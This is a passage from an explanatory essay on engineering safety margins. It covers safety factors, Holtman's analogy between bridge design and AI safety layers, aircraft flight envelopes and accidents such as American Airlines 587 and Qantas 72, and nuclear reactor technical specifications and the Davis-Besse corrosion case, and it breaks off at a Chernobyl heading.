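NASA's narrower account of the safety factor is a problem for the claim about protection. Hansson says safety factors compensate for human error and imperfect theories of failure, among other things, whereas Zipay and colleagues leave both to analysts and inspectors. Modlin and Zipay add that a high factor cannot overcome brittle material failures.

A weaker form of Hansson's argument can survive this. It requires that extra strength help against unmodeled mechanisms, whether or not anybody intended it to, and a designer who works with probabilities can add extra strength too. The methods differ when engineers use a probability to justify removing strength. For example, they might trim the pin to 118.3 kN, where its calculated chance of failing equals the bracket's, and then a mechanism that nobody modeled, such as corrosion, might reduce each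 part's strength by 15 percent.

| Part | Mean strength | Calculated chance of failure | Chance after losing 15 percent of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 150 kN | 0.9 percent | 8 percent |
| Pin, original | 150 kN | 1.5 in 100 million | 0.03 percent |
| Pin, trimmed | 118.3 kN | 0.9 percent | 47 percent |

The bracket and the trimmed pin had the same calculated failure probability, but the pin is now about six times as likely to fail. The bracket's larger margin, meant to cover variation in castings and storms, also absorbed part of the corrosion. An engineer who compared only the calculated probabilities would have missed this difference. This seems to be the best reason for keeping a minimum factor even where good statistics exist.

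This is still a limited reason to keep safety factors, because reserve strength does little against a vibration like the one at Tacoma Narrows or a flaw that makes steel break well below its rated strength. Doorn and Hansson call safety factors "indispensable", which is therefore too strong if they mean against every hazard without a probability.

Gross errors are a problem for both methods. Thorburn and MacArthur wrote when European codes were making engineers rely more on partial safety factors (separate factors for separate loads and materials). They argued that overemphasizing these factors hides the real risk of failure. In their opinion, adjusting the factors affects economy and how well a structure serves its users, but the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction. The analysts who rated the Fern Hollow Bridge used the wrong asphalt thickness, which would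 also have given them the wrong failure probability.

Hansson's best-known example supports a different kind of protection, lifeboats. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger, so its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson then imagines a new ship that a risk analysis shows to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, so the analyst recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

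The refusal to leave out the lifeboats is persuasive, but lifeboats are a separate barrier that works even if everything the designers believed about the hull is false. A thicker hull is closer to a safety factor, and it might fail for the same reason as the original hull. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards, and safety factors belong among the reserves. Inherently safe design, such as replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one, removes a hazard, so nobody has to estimate how often it would have caused a fire.

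The lifeboat argument also has no stopping point. Any calculation may be wrong, so the same reasoning could justify a second or third set of lifeboats. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which engineers combine an uncertainty factor with an allowable risk, which makes their judgment about incomplete knowledge explicit. Someone still has to choose the size of the factor. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell conclude that safety factor rules are methods for reaching a decision and do not define what makes it right. They think people use the rules partly because they are simple and partly because people are unable or unwilling to wait for better data before judging.

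### Holtman's bridge and the idea of a safety culture

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes the same difficulty in AI safety. He designed a safety layer that would let people correct the goals of a hypothetical agent with artificial general intelligence after switching it on, and proved some of the layer's properties mathematically. A proof holds only inside a model, so the builder of a real agent must also make the physical system resemble the model closely enough. Holtman uses a bridge as an example of how engineers handle the gap between model and system.

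In Holtman's bridge example, the designer turns the drawing into a computer model made of many small connected pieces that deform under load. She runs it under many plausible combinations of conditions and requires the force on every piece of every steel beam to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor of 3. Holtman interprets the 3 as the result of investigating uncertainties and adding them up.

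Steel strength is the easiest part of the calculation, because the manufacturer's quality control usually gives good figures for how much it varies. Weather, earthquakes and future traffic are harder. Past records help the designer choose values to simulate, but the probability of extreme values remains uncertain. Oscillation is harder still, because certain winds can start a bridge deck moving, traffic can add to the movement, and drivers may react in unforeseen ways. Holtman expects the feedback in a complex AI learning algorithm to be even less tractable, especially if the algorithm learns by interacting with people.

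Oscillation doesn't fit well into a sum, though, because engineers handle it by reshaping the deck or adding damping, not by adding static strength. If AI systems fail mainly through feedback, a larger safety factor helps least with the part of Holtman's example that is most relevant to them.

Holtman thinks the designer relies on a safety culture because no calculation determines the last items in the sum. He defines a safety culture as a social consensus, specific to a kind of product, that supplies written and unwritten rules for "making safety related decisions under fundamental uncertainty". The phrase more often refers to how seriously an organization takes safety. Under Holtman's definition, the rules specify which models, simulations and physical tests a designer must complete before a product ships, and where she may rely on expert gut feeling. They might sort systems into classes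 with a minimum set of safety layers for each, or require her to run certain simulations, calculate a measure from the results and multiply it by 3.

This describes the history of the 1.5 factor better than any formula does. It also shows that the consensus includes a choice about how much harm to accept. Holtman notes that the safety culture in car engineering tolerates more deaths per kilometer than the one in aircraft design, and that some safety cultures put limiting liability ahead of safety for everyone affected. Safety cultures also change, sometimes because earlier practices led to a disaster.

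Consensus alone does not make a safety factor adequate. Bridge engineers can check their factors against a large stock of standing bridges, but a new safety culture for advanced AI would have no comparable record. Holtman does not propose a number for AI in his discussion of bridges and safety cultures. He argues that academic authors who identify a problem that has no clean scientific solution should not recommend a specific one. Practitioners inside a safety culture cannot avoid choosing, because they must eventually ship the design or abandon it.

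## The flight envelope and the assumptions behind it

A safety factor protects an airplane only if somebody has estimated the limit load well. That load depends mostly on how fast the airplane flies and how hard the pilot maneuvers, the two axes of the flight envelope diagram.

### Drawing the diagram

The load factor *n* is the wing's lift divided by the airplane's weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, when everyone on board feels twice as heavy. Lift increases with the square of the airspeed. It also increases with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

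The left edge of the diagram is the stall boundary. The stall speed, V<sub>S</sub>, is the slowest speed at which the wing can hold up the airplane's weight. The most lift the wing can produce at that speed equals the weight, so the highest load factor it can produce at any other speed V is

*n*<sub>max</sub> = (V ÷ V<sub>S</sub>)²

An airplane that stalls at 120 knots can therefore reach a load factor of at most 1.56 at 150 knots and 4.0 at 240 knots. No pilot can hold an airplane beyond this curve, because the wing would already have stalled.

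The top edge is a horizontal line at the limit load factor, usually 2.5 for a heavy transport airplane. A lower line, usually at −1, covers maneuvers in which the pilot pushes the nose down hard enough to lift people out of their seats. The right edge is the design diving speed, V<sub>D</sub>, the fastest speed at which the designers check these loads. Pilots must observe a lower speed limit, which leaves room for an accidental dive.

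The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design airspeeds* (2012) requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the edges of the flight envelope. The manufacturer must also use this envelope to determine the airplane's structural operating limits. Under eCFR's *Design airspeeds*, designers state speeds as equivalent airspeeds, or the sea-level speeds that would produce the same air pressure. One diagram can therefore cover both thin and thick air, except for effects that appear near the speed of sound.

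### Maneuvering speed

The stall curve meets the line for the limit load factor at the design maneuvering speed, V<sub>A</sub>. In its simplest form,

V<sub>A</sub> = V<sub>S</sub> × √(limit load factor) = 120 × √2.5 ≈ 190 knots

Below 190 knots, this airplane's wing stalls before it can produce lift equal to 2.5 times the airplane's weight. The table shows what happens if the pilot pulls the control column all the way back at various speeds, assuming the elevator is powerful enough to bring the wing to its critical angle.

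| Speed | Highest possible load factor | Effect on the wing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 knots | 1.56 | Stalls well below the limit load |
| 190 knots | 2.5 | Stalls at about the limit load |
| 232 knots | 3.75 | Reaches the ultimate load |
| 300 knots | 6.25 | Could break |

This is a good limit because it doesn't depend on why the pilot pulled. The stall relieves the wing whether she panicked, misread an instrument or swerved to avoid another airplane. It would also relieve the wing if she pulled for a reason nobody has thought of, as long as the danger comes from lift.

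Maneuvering speed falls as the airplane gets lighter. When the example airplane has burned enough fuel to reach 81 percent of its original weight, its stall speed is 108 knots and its maneuvering speed is 171. At 190 knots it could reach about 3.1 g. The wing would produce no more lift than before, but an engine weighs the same as it did at takeoff, so its mounts would have to hold it at 3.1 g instead of 2.5. Under eCFR's *Maneuvering speed*, the speed that manufacturers give to pilots may not exceed the design value.

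### Who keeps an airplane inside the envelope

Physics enforces the stall boundary, but people or machines have to enforce the other limits. Pilots stay below the maximum speed by watching the airspeed indicator. On an airplane with conventional controls, little besides the effort required keeps a pilot from pulling past 2.5 g at high speed. Certification rules require pitch control forces heavy enough that a pilot cannot easily overstress the airplane by accident. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) notes that the rules had no equivalent paragraph for roll or yaw (turning the nose left or right).

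Pilots keep the airplane within its limits partly by following its manual. The rules required the manual to state that pilots should use full rudder and aileron only below the maneuvering speed. Some airplanes also have mechanical limits, such as a rudder travel limiter, which reduces how far the rudder can move as speed increases. In fly-by-wire airplanes, computers process the pilot's commands before the control surfaces move, and can block a command that would take the airplane past a limit on load factor or angle of attack.

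All of these arrangements assume something about what the pilot will do. In 2001, a pilot did something that the designers of his airplane's tail had not been required to consider.

### American Airlines Flight 587

The load on an airplane's fin, the vertical part of the tail, depends mainly on two angles that the diagram does not show. The sideslip angle measures how far the airplane is flying sideways through the air, and the rudder angle measures how far the rudder, the hinged surface at the back of the fin, is turned. The stall argument for the wing doesn't apply to these angles, so designers calculate the fin's loads for particular gusts, engine failures and maneuvers.

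The American standard for the rudder described one maneuver. The pilot suddenly pushes a pedal as far as it will go, or with a force of 300 pounds, and holds it. The airplane swings sideways, typically to 1.5 or 1.6 times its final angle, and then settles. The pilot then returns the rudder to neutral. The standard did not cover a pilot releasing the rudder at the peak of the swing or pushing the opposite pedal. French and German authorities had raised the maximum speed for this maneuver from the maneuvering speed to the diving speed, but they had not added a second pedal push.

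On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York about 100 seconds behind a Boeing 747 and twice flew into its wake. At the second encounter the first officer, who was flying, pushed the right rudder pedal to its stop. He then pushed left, right, left and right again, all within about seven seconds. The airplane was traveling at 240 knots when he started and 251 when the fin broke off, both below the maneuvering speed of 270 knots in American's manual. All 260 people on board died, along with five on the ground.

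The NTSB simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the wake alone would have tilted the airplane by only about 10 degrees more and produced less than 2.5 degrees of sideslip. The rudder movements increased the sideslip to 11 to 12 degrees by the time the fin failed. At the peak of a swing, the load from the deflected rudder partly cancels the load from the sideslip. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that moment, the two loads add up, and the airplane swings back further than before. Repeated reversals in time with the airplane's motion make each swing larger.

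Investigators could compare the accident with a test. In 1986 Airbus had loaded a fin of the same structure until it broke. The bending load at the base of the fin in each case was:

- 0.86 million newton-meters at the A300-600's limit load
- 1.29 million at its ultimate load
- 1.68 million when the test fin broke
- 1.58 to 1.84 million, by the investigators' estimate, when Flight 587's fin broke

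The load on the fin in the accident was 1.83 to 2.14 times the limit load. The fin was about 30 percent stronger than the rules required, and it broke at about the load expected from the test. The investigators concluded that it had performed consistently with its design and certification. The fin had no defect, unlike the F-111 wing that broke off because of a forging flaw.

If the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin broke, the airplane's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back to nearly zero. The NTSB gives several reasons why he may have continued. He had reacted strongly to wakes before, and in 1997 a captain had counseled him about it. American's training program included a simulator exercise in which a large airplane's wake rolled the trainee's airplane steeply while the simulator suppressed the effect of the controls. The rudder pedals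 were also very sensitive at high speed. At 240 knots, about 30 pounds of force moved a pedal to its stop, after about 30 percent of the travel he would have felt in the ground check. He may have thought he was using a third of the rudder when he was using all that was available, and mistaken the airplane's response for the effect of the wake.

The board disagreed over how to rank these causes. The final report lists the rudder system ahead of the training program, and two members objected. One of them, Carol Carmody, argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours until a pilot with that training flew it. The service record gives her argument little support. Airbus counted six events above limit load that involved the rudder pedals, including Flight 587, all on the A300-600 and the A310. The investigators wanted regulators to consider modifying the rudder controls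 on both types. An older version of the A300 had no such events in 9.8 million hours. If all three types were equally prone to them, the chance that all six would occur on the two newer types would be about 6 percent, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Pilots had also misunderstood the maneuvering speed. Designers meant that below this speed the airplane could survive one full control input, about one axis, starting from steady flight. According to an American Airlines manager, most of the airline's pilots believed that it would survive alternating full rudder as well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged this belief by stating in a handbook that "any combination of flight control usage" should be safe below that speed. The belief is understandable, since the claim is nearly true of the wing and the control column.

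### The rule that followed

Flight 587 was the only airliner lost to rudder reversals, but other pilots had made them and survived. FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) lists four such events:

- In 1991 an Interflug A310 stalled repeatedly near Moscow, and its fin reached 1.55 times limit load.
- In 1997 the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an A300-600, lost control near Florida. The pilot reversed the rudder eight times, and the fin reached 1.53 times limit load.
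- In 2005 a pilot of a Provincial Airlines turboprop reversed the pedals after a stall in Newfoundland, without exceeding limit load.
- In 2008 four reversals on Air Canada Flight 190 took the fin 29 percent past limit load.

In the first two events, the airplanes exceeded their ultimate loads, and the FAA says they avoided a catastrophe only because their fins were stronger than the standard required. Zipay and colleagues would presumably call this serendipitous too. The 1997 event also left hidden damage. Afterward, Airbus told American that some areas of the airplane, particularly toward the tail, had sustained very high loads and needed a deep inspection. American's inspections found nothing wrong with the fin. In March 2002 a more thorough inspection, prompted by Flight 587, found that layers of the composite had separated at the right rear attachment, where Flight 587's fin had begun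 to break. Nobody could normally see that area without removing a pin, and the fin had stayed in service for almost five years.

The first remedy was to correct the manuals. The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) required them to warn that rapid, large alternating inputs may break the airplane at any speed. A member of the public objected that a pilot could not know what counts as "rapid and large". The FAA replied that the dictionary meanings were clear enough. This answer seems weak, because the first officer of Flight 587 may not have known that his inputs were large.

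There was already evidence that warnings would not be enough. A 2006 FAA-sponsored survey of airline pilots worldwide found that they used the rudder more than the agency's experts had thought, and often in ways that manufacturers did not recommend. Some reported reversing it, and many did not know, even after specific training, that they should avoid reversals below the maneuvering speed. The 2005 and 2008 events also happened after manuals and training had begun to warn against reversals.

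The FAA therefore proposed requiring new airplanes to survive a full push on the rudder pedal followed by three full reversals, each at the peak of the swing. Airbus and the business-jet maker Textron asked for a single reversal. They argued that reversals were rare, that the accident airplane was unusual, that one reversal would cover every other known event, and that better training would do more good than a stronger design. They also feared extra weight. The FAA defended three reversals with manufacturers' own data, which showed that the loads keep growing after the first reversal but hardly grow after the third. It responded to the concern about weight by predicting that most applicants would comply through software. It estimated the total cost at about $1.07 million over ten years for four new models.

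Airbus also asked to comply by installing monitors that would warn a pilot about inappropriate rudder use. The agency refused because pilots had reversed the rudder when they were busy and startled, and it did not expect them to react well to a warning in those conditions.

The final rule, section 25.353, treats the loads from the three reversals as ultimate loads, so designers do not multiply them by 1.5. If the three reversals produce twice the old limit load on a fin, the fin must withstand 2.0 times the old limit load, a third more than the 1.5 times required before. If regulators had classed the reversal load as a limit load, the fin would have had to withstand 3.0 times the old limit load. The FAA justified this choice on the grounds that multiple reversals are rare, which is reasonable, but it means that no separate safety factor covers the designer's assumptions about the pilot. The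 rule exempts airplanes with unpowered rudders, on which the agency found no record of full reversals, and it mainly affects new designs.

The main lesson of Flight 587 is that a flight envelope depends on assumptions about how the pilot will behave. The old standard assumed a pilot who pushes a rudder pedal once, waits, and lets go. An FAA witness told the NTSB that no evidence since 1953 had suggested the resulting loads were too low, and for pilots who behaved that way they probably were not. A larger safety factor would have helped only if it were above about 2, because a lower one would not have required Airbus to build a stronger fin than the one that broke.

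The new standard also relies on assumptions about the pilot, but it depends less on predicting what he will do. Because the loads level off after three reversals, designing for three is nearly enough for ten. The designer also assumes that the pilot reverses at the worst moment of each swing, so she doesn't need to know how pilots time their inputs. The first officer was trying to steady the airplane, but his timing was close to the worst possible for the fin. The rule still covers only rudder inputs, and flying below the maneuvering speed does not protect an airplane against full inputs in several axes at once.

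### Automatic protection and its sensors

Manufacturers can meet the new rule with software that limits how far the rudder moves, whatever the pilot does with the pedals. The FAA's *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022) lets manufacturers count on functions like this that are normally active in flight. If the crew would not notice a function's failure, the chance that it has failed should be below 1 in 1,000. That chance is the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the fault could go unnoticed. A function that fails once in 100,000 hours passes if mechanics check it every 50 hours (1 in 2,000) but not if they check it every 200 hours (1 in 500).

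Manufacturers also do not have to consider other failures together with the reversals, because the reversals are so unlikely. This reasoning works if the failure and the pilot's mistake are unrelated, but on Air France Flight 447 a single event caused both.

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, so the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a simpler control mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there. The airplane climbed, slowed down, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In the normal mode, the same stick movement would not have stalled the wing.

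The warnings depended on sensors as well. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Withdrawing the protection was defensible, since acting on a false speed could have been dangerous. But the crew then had to fly by hand near the edge of the envelope, at night and with unreliable instruments, when the computers would ordinarily have kept them away from that edge. When a machine enforces a limit, it also changes what its operators practice, so they may find the limit hardest to keep by hand just after the machine stops enforcing it.

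Eight months earlier, the protection on another A330 had failed in the opposite way, by acting when it should not have. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on October 7, 2008. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply air data began sending false spikes in angle of attack and other readings. Two minutes later the flight computers responded by pitching the airplane down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers suffered injuries.

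Having three units should have prevented this, since the other two were working correctly. But ATSB (2011) found a flaw in how the computers processed the readings, which in a very specific situation let several spikes from one unit produce a nose-down command. The computers normally ignored a spike by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike that arrived as this period ended could get through. The redundancy covered a unit that failed plainly, but the designers had not allowed for one that produced spikes at that interval, so the protection itself contained an unmodeled mechanism.

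Earlier flights had given Airbus little warning. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators as saying that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any single unit cannot affect it. Nobody established what had set off the spikes, but the new algorithm limits the effect of a faulty unit whatever the cause.

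If protection withdraws readily when its sensors disagree, the designer risks another Flight 447, but if it persists, it may act on bad data. Better sensors and comparisons between them reduce both risks, but the designer must still judge which error is worse. On Flight 72, FlightGlobal reports, the command lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost all unbelted occupants to the ceiling. The load factor fell to about −0.8, which is within the usual limit of −1. The envelope's limits are set for the structure, so staying within them does not ensure that the people inside are safe.

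## Operating limits in nuclear power plants

American regulators rely heavily on the fact that a reactor, unlike an airplane in flight, can shut down. A plant's license contains a long list of limits, and most come with a deadline for fixing the problem or shutting down the reactor. Shutdown ends the chain reaction, which gives people time for repairs, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant has to keep cooling it.

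### The tiers of a license

The limits stand in an appendix to the license called the technical specifications. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* rule, first issued in 1968, requires them to cover six kinds of item:

- A safety limit, once exceeded, requires a shutdown, and the plant may not restart until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.
- A limiting safety system setting is the value at which an automatic protective device acts. Where the variable has a safety limit, the device must correct the situation before the plant reaches that limit.
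- A limiting condition for operation sets a minimum for the plant's equipment.
- A surveillance requirement is a test, calibration or inspection to confirm that the plant is meeting the other limits.
- Design features are materials and arrangements that would significantly affect safety if somebody altered them.
- Administrative controls cover organization, procedures, record-keeping, review and reporting.

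Safety limits protect three barriers: the metal tubes around the fuel (the cladding), the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building.

A company applying for a license must also summarize the reasons, known as the bases, for its limits. The bases are not part of the technical specifications, but operators and inspectors rely on them to interpret the limits. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling water reactors, tells readers to always consult the bases before settling a question about a limit.

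### Reactor pressure, from normal to forbidden

A pressurized water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid at around 600°F by holding it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The table lists the pressure at each tier for a typical Westinghouse plant, in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig). The automatic settings and the safety limit come from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a template revised in 2021 in which each plant substitutes its own values.

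| Pressure (psig) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1,850 | Emergency injection of cooling water starts |
| 1,900 | Automatic shutdown for low pressure |
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,385 | Automatic shutdown for high pressure |
| 2,485 | Design pressure |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |

An automatic shutdown, or trip, drops the control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The high-pressure trip is 150 psi above normal pressure, which leaves room for ordinary fluctuations. It is 350 psi below the safety limit because sensors have errors and pressure can keep rising after the trip. Signals take time, and the rods may need up to 2.2 seconds to fall. Technicians set the trip at 2,385 psig, but the specifications permit an instrument channel to drift as high as 2,396 psig. If the pressure keeps rising, spring-loaded safety valves open at about the design pressure without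 electricity or a signal.

The safety limit is 110 percent of the design pressure, rounded to the nearest 5 psi. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, NRC (2014) lists the unrounded figure, 2,733.5 psig. The vessel would not be expected to break at that pressure. Before a plant first runs, its pressure parts must pass a test at 125 percent of the design pressure, about 3,106 psig, so a reactor at its safety limit is still below the pressure its parts withstood when new.

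The trip works the same way whether a valve closed, the turbine stopped or somebody made a mistake. But the 2,735 psig limit is based on a warm, sound vessel. Cold steel is more brittle, so separate limits restrict pressure at low temperatures. For the same reason, operators who exceed the safety limit at power have an hour to reduce the pressure and shut down the reactor, but only five minutes to reduce the pressure if the reactor was already shut down.

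### Equipment that has to work

A limiting condition for operation usually concerns standby equipment, so a plant can fail to meet its license while every gauge in the control room shows a normal value. For example, taking an emergency pump apart for repair does not change the reactor's pressure or temperature. It matters only if an accident happens before the pump is back in service.

Since 1995, NRC regulations have required a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria.

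| Criterion | Example in a boiling water reactor |
|---|---|
| Control-room instruments that detect serious degradation of the cooling system's pressure boundary | Monitors on the sumps that collect leaks |
| A variable, design feature or restriction that an accident analysis takes as its starting point | Water level in the pool that condenses escaping steam |
| Equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit an analyzed accident | Emergency core cooling |
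| Equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety | Instruments that stop the recirculation pumps if the control rods fail to go in |

The two kinds of limit overlap somewhat, because the starting points of accident calculations include process variables. Westinghouse plants, for example, have a limiting condition on the pressure, temperature and flow of the cooling water, since the calculations assume initial values for all three. Operating experience can also lead to limiting conditions on equipment whose importance the original accident analysis missed.

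Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, explains the limiting condition for the four accumulators in a Westinghouse plant, which are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses pressure, the nitrogen pushes the water into the vessel without any pump. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. The limiting condition requires all four tanks to be available when the reactor is running. If the boron concentration in one tank is wrong, the crew has a completion time of 72 hours to correct it. For any other fault in one tank, the completion time is 24 hours. If the crew misses the deadline, it must shut the reactor down within 6 hours and reduce its pressure below 1,000 psi within 12.

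Suppose an operator finds one tank short of water at 8 a.m. on Monday. The crew has until 8 a.m. on Tuesday to refill it. If they fail, the reactor must be off by 2 p.m. and below 1,000 psi by 8 p.m. If they find a second tank out of action, they have only 7 hours to shut down, starting at once.

The time limit starts when someone discovers the fault, so the protection also depends on how often operators check. They check the water volume every 12 hours, but they need to check the boron concentration only every 31 days and soon after adding water. The general rules let a plant extend a test interval by a quarter, so the concentration could be wrong for almost 39 days before the 72-hour limit started.

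Lochbaum suggests using completion times as a guide to importance, and infers from them that boron matters less than the amount of water. That is a reasonable rough guide, though completion times presumably also depend on how long repairs take.

The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all power reactor licensees, explains that a plant may operate during a completion time without meeting the single failure criterion. This criterion requires a safety system to do its job even after any one of its components fails. A plant with two emergency diesel generators meets the criterion, but no longer does if one breaks down. The letter calls the 72 hours allowed for repair a "temporary relaxation" of the criterion.

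The relaxation is tolerable because it is short. If the plant expected to need emergency power once in 1,000 years, the chance of needing it within a particular 72 hours would be about 1 in 120,000. Plants can now join a program that calculates longer completion times from their own probabilistic risk assessments. The program caps these times at 30 days, whatever the calculation shows, and a plant may not use it to voluntarily take every redundant part of a required system out of service. These limits are similar to keeping a minimum safety factor even where good statistics exist.

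Most limiting conditions cover one fault at a time because, as the letter explains, there are too many possible combinations to list. A general rule applies when no instruction fits the plant's condition or the crew cannot carry out the instructions they have. The crew must start acting within 1 hour, shut the reactor down within 7 hours, and bring it to cold shutdown, with its water below about 200°F, within 37 hours, all counted from the same starting point. These deadlines are suited to human crews, and automatic trips handle events that need a faster response.

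This rule is probably the part of the license that deals most directly with unforeseen conditions. Because of it, the crew knows what to do about a combination of faults even if nobody has analyzed that combination. The rule depends on shutdown being safe from whatever state the plant is in.

### The accidents behind the numbers

By law, engineers must derive the technical specifications from the plant's safety analysis report. In the training manual's example, if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 psig, the license will contain a limit of 1,325 psig. The analysis covers a chosen set of events, called design-basis accidents, that the plant must be able to handle.

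The required number of accumulators depends on the accident that analysts assume. Three tanks hold enough water to protect the core, but the license requires four because the analysts assume that a main cooling pipe breaks and the contents of one tank pour out through the break. Water from the other three, along with the pumped supplies that follow, has to keep the cladding at or below 2,200°F. Because the analysis already counts one tank as lost, the requirement does not allow for an accident that disables two, which could push the cladding past that temperature.

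Even some safety limits depend on a model. Fuel rods transfer heat well while small bubbles form on their surface and drift away. If the heat becomes too intense, a film of steam covers the rod and its temperature jumps, a cliff-edge effect. No instrument measures how close a rod is to this point, so engineers calculate the ratio of the heat flow that would cause the film to the actual heat flow, using formulas fitted to laboratory tests. The Westinghouse template requires the ratio to stay at or above 1.17 with one pair of formulas, while the AP1000's limit is 1.14 with another. The margin above 1 allows for uncertainty in the predictions, so the limit changes with the formula.

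The license also contains a check on the model. Before each fuel cycle, engineers predict the core's reactivity, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die out. A limiting condition requires the measured value to stay within 1 percent of the prediction. If it does not, operators have 7 days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis and set suitable restrictions. If they do not finish in that time, they must shut the plant down within 6 hours.

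A discrepancy between predicted and measured reactivity shows that the analysis is incomplete or wrong, even if nobody knows how. This makes the check more useful than a pressure limit against unmodeled mechanisms that affect reactivity. However, engineers may adjust the predictions to match the measurements during the first 60 days of full-power operation, which can hide an early error of less than 1 percent.

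### A cap on the radioactive material

The NRC's new licensing rules, known as Part 53, use the fact that a plant cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that a 2019 law directed the agency to write rules that do not assume a particular reactor technology. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* describes the Part 53 rules as optional and gives their effective date as April 29, 2026, so they have no operating record yet.

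The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires a plant licensed this way to limit its inventory of radioactive materials that could cause a release above the safety criteria in an analyzed design-basis accident. The plant must also have operating limits, limiting conditions and surveillance requirements much like those of older plants.

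That last condition makes the cap depend more on the accident mechanism than it first appears. Suppose the safety criteria would tolerate a release of 10 units of some material, and the worst analyzed accident would release 1 percent of the plant's inventory. The inventory limit would then be 1,000 units. If an unanalyzed accident released 5 percent of that, 50 units would escape, five times the tolerable amount. The cap still guarantees that no accident can release more than 1,000 units, which no limit on pressure or temperature could do. But only the analysis supports the claim that a release would stay within 10 units.

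Designers might limit the radioactive material in a very small reactor so tightly that even a total release would be tolerable, and then they would hardly need to know how a release could happen. A large power reactor could not operate under such a limit. The specifications of older plants do limit the radioactivity of the cooling water, and their licensed power level restricts how much short-lived radioactive material builds up in the fuel.

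The older rules may change too. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC finished Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations prompted by a presidential order.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. More than six inches of steel had corroded away beside one of the nozzles through which the control rods enter. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's pressure. Designers had included the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it for strength.

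The cooling water, which contained boric acid, had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and corroded the ordinary steel around it. Engineers knew that boric acid could do this, and the NRC had warned plants about it in 1988. But many expected water leaking onto the hot vessel head to boil off and leave dry crystals, which do little damage, so they had not anticipated corrosion on this scale there.

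The license set two limits on leakage. It allowed none through the pressure boundary, meaning the metal of the vessel and pipes, and up to 1 gallon a minute from sources the operators had not identified. Operators estimated the unidentified leakage from how much water was missing from the system. In the last years before the discovery it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 gallons a minute, well within the limit. But water was also leaking through the pressure boundary, which violated the license. The operators could not tell this from their estimate, because it did not distinguish a cracked nozzle from a worn valve seal.

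A limit on leakage protects a plant if leakage increases with damage, as it often does when a crack lengthens. At Davis-Besse, the crack leaked little water, but the acid in that water dissolved a great deal of steel. The reactor's pressure was also normal, but pressure readings do not measure how much metal is left. As on the Fern Hollow Bridge, the variables with limits stayed within their permitted ranges while corrosion removed the strength that the safety margin depended on.

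Workers found the hole during a repair, not because of an operating limit. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to inspect their nozzles after dangerous cracks appeared at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. It wanted the most susceptible plants to finish by the end of the year, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The inspection there found cracks. While workers were repairing one nozzle, it moved unexpectedly, and they found the hole after clearing away the boric acid around it.

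There had been other signs. Rust had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the containment building since 1999, and in 2000 the plant had restarted with some boric acid still on the vessel head. An NRC task force later concluded that the company and the agency could have prevented the damage by following up on what they already knew. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of vessel heads at plants of this type. Aviation had responded similarly to fatigue, adding inspections for damage that a load limit could not reveal.

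### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

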